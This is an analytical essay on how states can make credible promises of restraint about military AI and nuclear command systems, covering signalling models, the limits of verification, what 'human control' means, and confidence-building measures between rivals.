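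States' preference for limits that barely affect their plans explains most of the pattern. China accepted a narrow rule about something it did not plan to do, the United States had made a promise that required little change from the Pentagon, and both have avoided rules about weapons they are buying. This theory also explains why agreement got wider and vaguer between 2024 and 2026. It does not easily explain why Russia didn't make the same statement, which would have required little of it too. The war in Ukraine may account for that, but needing a special reason for each exception weakens the theory.

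One success among a handful of pledges is weak evidence that going first influences rivals. If rivals matched one pledge in five for unrelated reasons, there would still be a 59% chance of at least one match after four pledges.

The Lima statement is even weaker evidence because it required China to give up little. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that America's going first makes China more likely to agree. If that is true, China would accept a statement that required it to give up nothing 80% of the time. If it is false, China would still accept 60% of the time, because the statement suits it anyway. Seeing China accept should raise the researcher's confidence only to about 57%. If China had instead given up a weapon it wanted, and the chances of its doing so were 30% if the theory is true and 5% if it is false, the researcher's confidence should rise to about 86%.

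These cases also don't support the opposite claim, that restraint in military AI invites rivals to take advantage. China asked its suppliers for a wide range of military AI in 2023 and 2024, after the American pledges. But the United States was still building the same things, so there was no gap in American forces for China to exploit.

The American retreat since 2025 offers a slightly better test. If China's declared restraint depended on America's, it should have weakened once the United States began voting against UN texts and refusing to sign summit documents. China had already stopped signing the summit documents in 2024, and in November 2026 Xi was still calling for human control of AI. His consistency could mean that China has its own reasons for wanting that control, that it sees a way to look responsible beside the United States without constraining its own armed forces, or both.

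## What makes a promise of restraint believable

A promise is evidence of restraint only if a state that meant to break it would be less likely to make it. A government secretly automating its nuclear launches would have as much reason as any other to declare that humans make the launch decisions. Rivals learn little from such a declaration unless something about it would deter an insincere government from making it.

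### What a pledge does to a rival's belief

States can make promises of restraint believable with costly signals, which are acts that a state with hostile plans would find too expensive or risky to imitate. Kydd (2000) argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that these signals work when trustworthy states will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that a state is holding back. Sincere states make the pledge 90% of the time, and insincere ones make it 80% of the time because they give up almost nothing by doing so. Of 100 states, 36 sincere ones and 48 insincere ones would make the pledge, so it raises the rival's belief only to 36 in 84, or about 43%. If the pledge requires a sacrifice that cuts the insincere rate to 20%, only 12 insincere states join the 36 sincere ones, and the belief rises to 36 in 48, or 75%. The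 threshold in the stag hunt was one-half, so only the second pledge gives the rival reason to stop building.

| | Sincere states that pledge | Insincere states that pledge | Belief after a pledge | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 90% | 80% | 43% | 25% |
| A cost that deters mainly insincere states | 90% | 20% | 75% | 8% |
| A cost that deters both | 50% | 20% | 63% | 29% |

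A state that stays silent loses some trust even when the pledge is only words, so a reluctant government has a reason to sign. If the pledge carries a burden that deters sincere states too, the rival's confidence that a pledging state is sincere still rises above one-half, but half of the sincere states then stay silent and are trusted less than before.

Offensive realists, who think states have to assume the worst about each other, doubt that a gesture of restraint can show sincerity. They argue that any such gesture is either safe enough for hostile states to copy or too dangerous for sincere states to risk. Kydd later modelled two states that deal with each other twice, and found that there is always a range of gestures that sincere states will risk and hostile states won't copy. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out the model with simple payoffs. If both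 states cooperate, a benign state gets 2 and a hostile one gets 1. A state that exploits the other's cooperation gets 1 if it is benign and 2 if it is hostile, while the exploited state loses 1. If neither cooperates, both get 0.

With these payoffs, a benign state dealing with another only once should cooperate if it is more than 50% sure that the other is benign. If they deal twice, it can start with a less important issue. When each state thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is benign, the first issue has to be between 40% and about 67% as important as the second. Below that range, a hostile state may cooperate at first so that it can exploit the other later, and above it, a benign state won't take the risk. If each sees only a 10% chance, the range shrinks to between 20% and 25%, so two very distrustful governments would have to judge the importance of the first step quite precisely.

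When Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory, steps of middling importance did build the most trust, but much less than the model predicts. Even the best signals left players with considerable doubt, and pairs of benign players often ended up competing. Low trust at the start also made cooperation harder, although in theory the players only needed to begin with a smaller step. For two navies, a middling step might be withdrawing underwater sensors from near the other's submarine ports for a year, which is a bigger concession than a statement at a summit but a much smaller one than scrapping the sensors.

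In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) used a model of crisis bargaining to show that an adversary's "cheap talk", meaning statements that do not directly harm the speaker, can change what a state believes about the adversary's intentions. This effect is probably stronger for threats than for promises. A state that makes a threat takes a risk, because the other side may arm or find allies in response, whereas a promise of restraint carries no such danger. Friendly acts may also be less convincing than hostile ones. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment, Kim (2022) found that Americans took other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of friendlier signals.

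### Enough proof without too much exposure

Inspection could replace trust by letting a state see its rival's forces. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom accept it. Inspectors must see enough to be likely to catch cheating, but not so much that their own government could use what they learn to win a war or an arms race. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two states can make a deal only if spies and satellites provide enough proof without inspectors.

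How much proof a rival needs depends on how quickly cheating could succeed. Suppose a secret programme costs 2 units and is worth 50 if it succeeds. The state loses 20 units of benefits from the agreement if inspectors catch the programme, or once the finished weapon comes to light. If the programme has a 10% chance of succeeding before the next inspection, a 6% chance of detection is enough to make cheating a losing choice on average. If the chance of success is 30%, inspectors need a 50% chance of detecting it.

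In Coe and Vaynman's starkest case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam had good reason to keep inspectors out of his palaces even with no weapons in them, but American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

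Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. To reveal less, American and Soviet negotiators in the 1980s dropped a proposal to inspect any site at any time and agreed on a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor could identify a banned missile without exposing the design of a permitted one.

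A third party could inspect everything and report only whether the state had complied, but both sides would have to trust it. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals that expected deception willing to risk a deal with intensive verification.

### Inspecting software

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 military technologies to work out which ones states can limit. They asked how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use each technology. Civilian and military nuclear plants look much alike, but they are fairly isolated from everything else, so inspectors can visit them without learning much about the rest of a country's military. Drones, cyber weapons and space systems are hard to tell apart from civilian products and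 are used almost everywhere. States have rarely managed to limit technologies of this kind, and Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into this group.

Software makes each part of inspection harder. A state can show inspectors one program and run a copy of another elsewhere. It can remove a banned function before a visit and restore it afterwards with an update. The same image-recognition model can count lorries for a delivery company or missile launchers for an air force, depending on the data and instructions it gets. An inspector who could examine a state's software closely enough to rule out cheating would also learn how to fool it.

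Nuclear inspectors can often check compliance by taking measurements. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20, which looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable instrument can show how an AI system will behave. Researchers are studying what happens inside these systems, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that every expert would accept.

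Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about superintelligence, because they think a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. If they are right, such a project would be easier to inspect than a typical targeting program. Their argument doesn't help much with ordinary military AI, which armed forces can adapt from commercial models. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is more isolated than most military software, but a state would be least willing to let foreign inspectors examine it.

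### What "a human decides" can mean

Two states can make the same promise of human control and run very different systems. In one, software marks a possible missile launch on a screen, and officers examine the sensor data before they advise the president. In the other, software combines the data, concludes that an attack is under way and recommends a response, which an officer has 30 seconds to approve or reject. If each system wrongly reported ten attacks, the officers with time to check might reject nine and the hurried officer only two, even though a human would have made every decision in both systems.

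The label can also stop being true during a mission. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that some munitions can switch between attacking when a person authorises it and attacking when their own software decides. They also note that an advisory system can shape a decision to kill without firing a weapon. They propose basing oversight on behaviour instead. A system would need extra scrutiny if its machine learning brings risks such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings and also helps choose targets or advises on lethal force with some autonomy.

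A government could use their test to regulate its own forces, but a rival would need access to apply it. The best proof of human control would probably be a record of how often officers had rejected the machine's advice and how long they took, but a rival could also learn from that record which inputs had confused the software. It would be safer for states to agree on definitions, such as a minimum time for review or a rule that officers must see evidence from a second kind of sensor, though neither side could easily check that the other was following them.

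### The measures in *Demonstrating Restraint*

Patell and Guest give an unusually full list of ways the United States could make a believable promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. They worry that without such a promise, rivals might go to war to prevent a decisive American lead.

Two difficulties affect almost everything on the list. America's behaviour today is little evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power, and its intentions could change with a new government or with the power itself. If exploiting the lead were worth 100 and breaking the promise damaged America's reputation by 20, an aggressive government would break it. Spending money up front to signal restraint doesn't help either. Suppose avoiding a war is worth 10 to a restrained government, and an aggressive one expects a further 100 from exploiting its lead later. A gesture that cost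 15 would deter only the restrained government.

Promises about most weapons are easier to believe because a state gains less by breaking them. A state with a secure second strike would gain little by secretly letting software launch its missiles, and the damage to its reputation could easily outweigh that gain. Software that could find most of a rival's missiles is closer to the case that concerns Patell and Guest. The danger that a new government will change its mind applies to any weapon.

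Diplomacy is the least demanding measure Patell and Guest discuss. Repeated talks can give a rival some evidence of American aims and let Washington find out whether anyone believes its assurances. But a government gives up nothing by offering private assurances, so Patell and Guest see talks mainly as a way to arrange stronger measures. On NC3, talks could at least establish what each side means by human control.

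The United States could also restrict the AI itself. Developers could include respect for other countries' sovereignty in the specifications they write for how their models should behave. But they cannot reliably make models follow a specification, and anyone who has a model's internal parameters can easily undo its training to refuse certain requests. A military equivalent might forbid planning software to recommend a nuclear launch, a rule that would be easy to write but almost impossible for a rival to check. Limits could also be built into the chips that run AI, but the technology may take several years to develop. An AI without dangerous skills of its own could still help scientists design weapons, and chip limits would probably miss targeting programs small enough to run on a drone.

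Other measures would change how the government works:

- **Appointments.** The president could give senior posts to people with a record of restraint. Rivals may not know the record, and the person may leave or behave differently with more power. This could apply to nuclear commanders too, though only the president can order nuclear use.
- **Internal rules.** The government could audit its AI, restrict access to models without safeguards and change specifications only through a public process. The cost is delay. The signal is fairly weak, because governments want controllable AI anyway, but the same rules would suit NC3, where mistakes are most dangerous.
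- **Secret weapons programmes.** The defence secretary can limit what Congress hears about some of the most secret programmes. Ending this option for weapons developed with AI would make them harder to hide from lawmakers, but might also tell rivals that such weapons were on the way.
- **War powers.** Congress could require consultation before a first strike and earlier reports on covert action. A president would lose some speed and secrecy. An earlier bill covered combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, which an hour-long attack by machines would escape. For nuclear weapons, a rule limited to first use would not delay retaliation.

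Patell and Guest also suggest that the Pentagon could revise its directive on autonomous weapons or adopt a policy against first strikes. The revision Trump ordered in June 2026 is an opportunity to do this, though they warn that rivals might take changes to the directive as a hint of new capabilities.

The most speculative proposals would reduce America's freedom to change its mind. In an escrow arrangement, America could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if America broke its promise. The chips would have to be valuable enough for the threat of losing them to deter America, and an aggressive America might take them back by force. Armed forces are also unlikely to run nuclear warning systems on computers that a foreign government could switch off.

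"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would have to make up much of the arsenal, and rivals would need proof that nobody could remove that restriction. The software would also have to detect an attack, so false warnings would again be a problem. A geographical limit is simpler, since a missile or drone that disables itself in a rival's airspace only has to detect its own location. This limit might suit drones that could track mobile launchers.

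Automatic degradation would shut down important American assets, such as military data centres, if evidence showed that the United States had struck first. An enemy could try to fake that evidence and disarm the country without attacking it. Applying automatic degradation to NC3 would be reckless, because the system has to work when the president needs it.

Patell and Guest think any one of these measures would probably be inadequate, but several together might work, especially if rivals already doubt that a decisive lead is possible. For weapons and NC3, laws and internal rules look more useful than the exotic devices because they make a promise slower and more embarrassing to reverse. That may be enough when a state has little to gain by breaking it.

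### Smaller steps between rivals

Rivals can also reassure each other without limiting what either side owns. Fujimoto and Benz describe confidence-building measures as reducing risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed cuts. Most of the nuclear specialists in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey supported such measures. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest that states concentrate on managing what others do with AI, because actions are easier to observe than capabilities. However, states that take this approach can respond only after the damage is done.

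Advance notice is the most familiar way to make a promise of restraint believable. Since 1988, an agreement has required the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. States could also give notice of large exercises with autonomous ships or aircraft, and rivals could watch to see whether the exercises matched the notice. Notices about software would be less useful, because a navy may update its programs every week and a rival could not check what had changed.

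An incident channel lets officials explain an accident before the other side retaliates. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The 1972 agreement forbade ships from simulating attacks on each other, and naval officers met regularly to discuss complaints. Such channels can fail. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 will need people on both sides who are allowed to talk during a crisis.

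Shared test standards could make accidents rarer even between states that distrust each other. Without handing over their programs, two governments might agree that warning software must pass tests with missing data, faulty sensors and deliberate deception, and that officers must practise rejecting its advice. But a state has its own reasons to want reliable software, so its agreement to test is weak evidence of its intentions. Because detailed results would expose weaknesses, states would probably share their test methods but not their scores.

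Limits on hardware and deployments are easier to check. States could agree to keep underwater drones out of the waters where each other's nuclear-armed submarines patrol, or not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft. Satellites and patrols could find some violations but would miss others, because small underwater drones are hard to detect. States could also keep improving their software for finding submarines in the laboratory, though the limits would prevent them from using it to its full effect. Accepting such limits would also make a promise of restraint more believable, since a state planning a disarming strike would be giving up something it needed.

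The last step is a promise not to attack nuclear command systems through computer networks. Both sides benefit if warnings and orders get through. Melanie Sisson's more modest proposal would let only people start such an attack. The full promise would be hard to keep because some satellites and communication links also serve conventional forces, and a commander might want to disable them in an ordinary war. Spies also enter these networks to gather information, and the victim cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. A ban on all intrusion would be clearer than a ban on attacks, but intelligence agencies would be reluctant to accept it.

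### Whether a promise nobody can check is worthless

Even if rivals don't believe a promise of restraint, it can change how the government that made it behaves. An official who wants to reject a contractor's proposal for automated launch can point to a published policy, and lawyers and auditors can ask whether a programme complies. After Nixon gave up biological weapons and toxins, American officials destroyed the stockpiles even though no foreign inspector could force them to. The CIA nevertheless kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, and when a Senate committee revealed this in 1975, it caused a scandal because the stock violated Nixon's policy.

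A pledge that is easy to make can slowly become more believable if cheating would risk exposure. Suppose the rival in the first example is 43% confident that the pledge is being kept, and any cheating would have a 5% chance of being exposed each year. After ten years without exposure, its confidence would be about 56%, enough for it to hold back in the stag hunt. If the yearly chance were only 1%, its confidence would be about 45%. Countries with a free press and an independent legislature therefore have an advantage, because their cheating is more likely to be exposed. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for many years, so a clean record is weaker evidence of restraint in a closed state. It is also weak evidence about a government that has just taken office.

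Sceptics worry that a promise of restraint could bind American officials but not Chinese or Russian ones, leaving the United States worse off. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington tends to keep to arms-control agreements long after its opponents have stopped, and is reluctant to accuse them of violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process.

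How much a country loses if its rival cheats depends on what it has promised to give up. A ban on automated launch is worth keeping even if a rival cheats, because it protects the country that adopts it. A promise to give up better ways of finding enemy submarines would require much stronger proof that the rival was complying, and that proof would be much harder to get.
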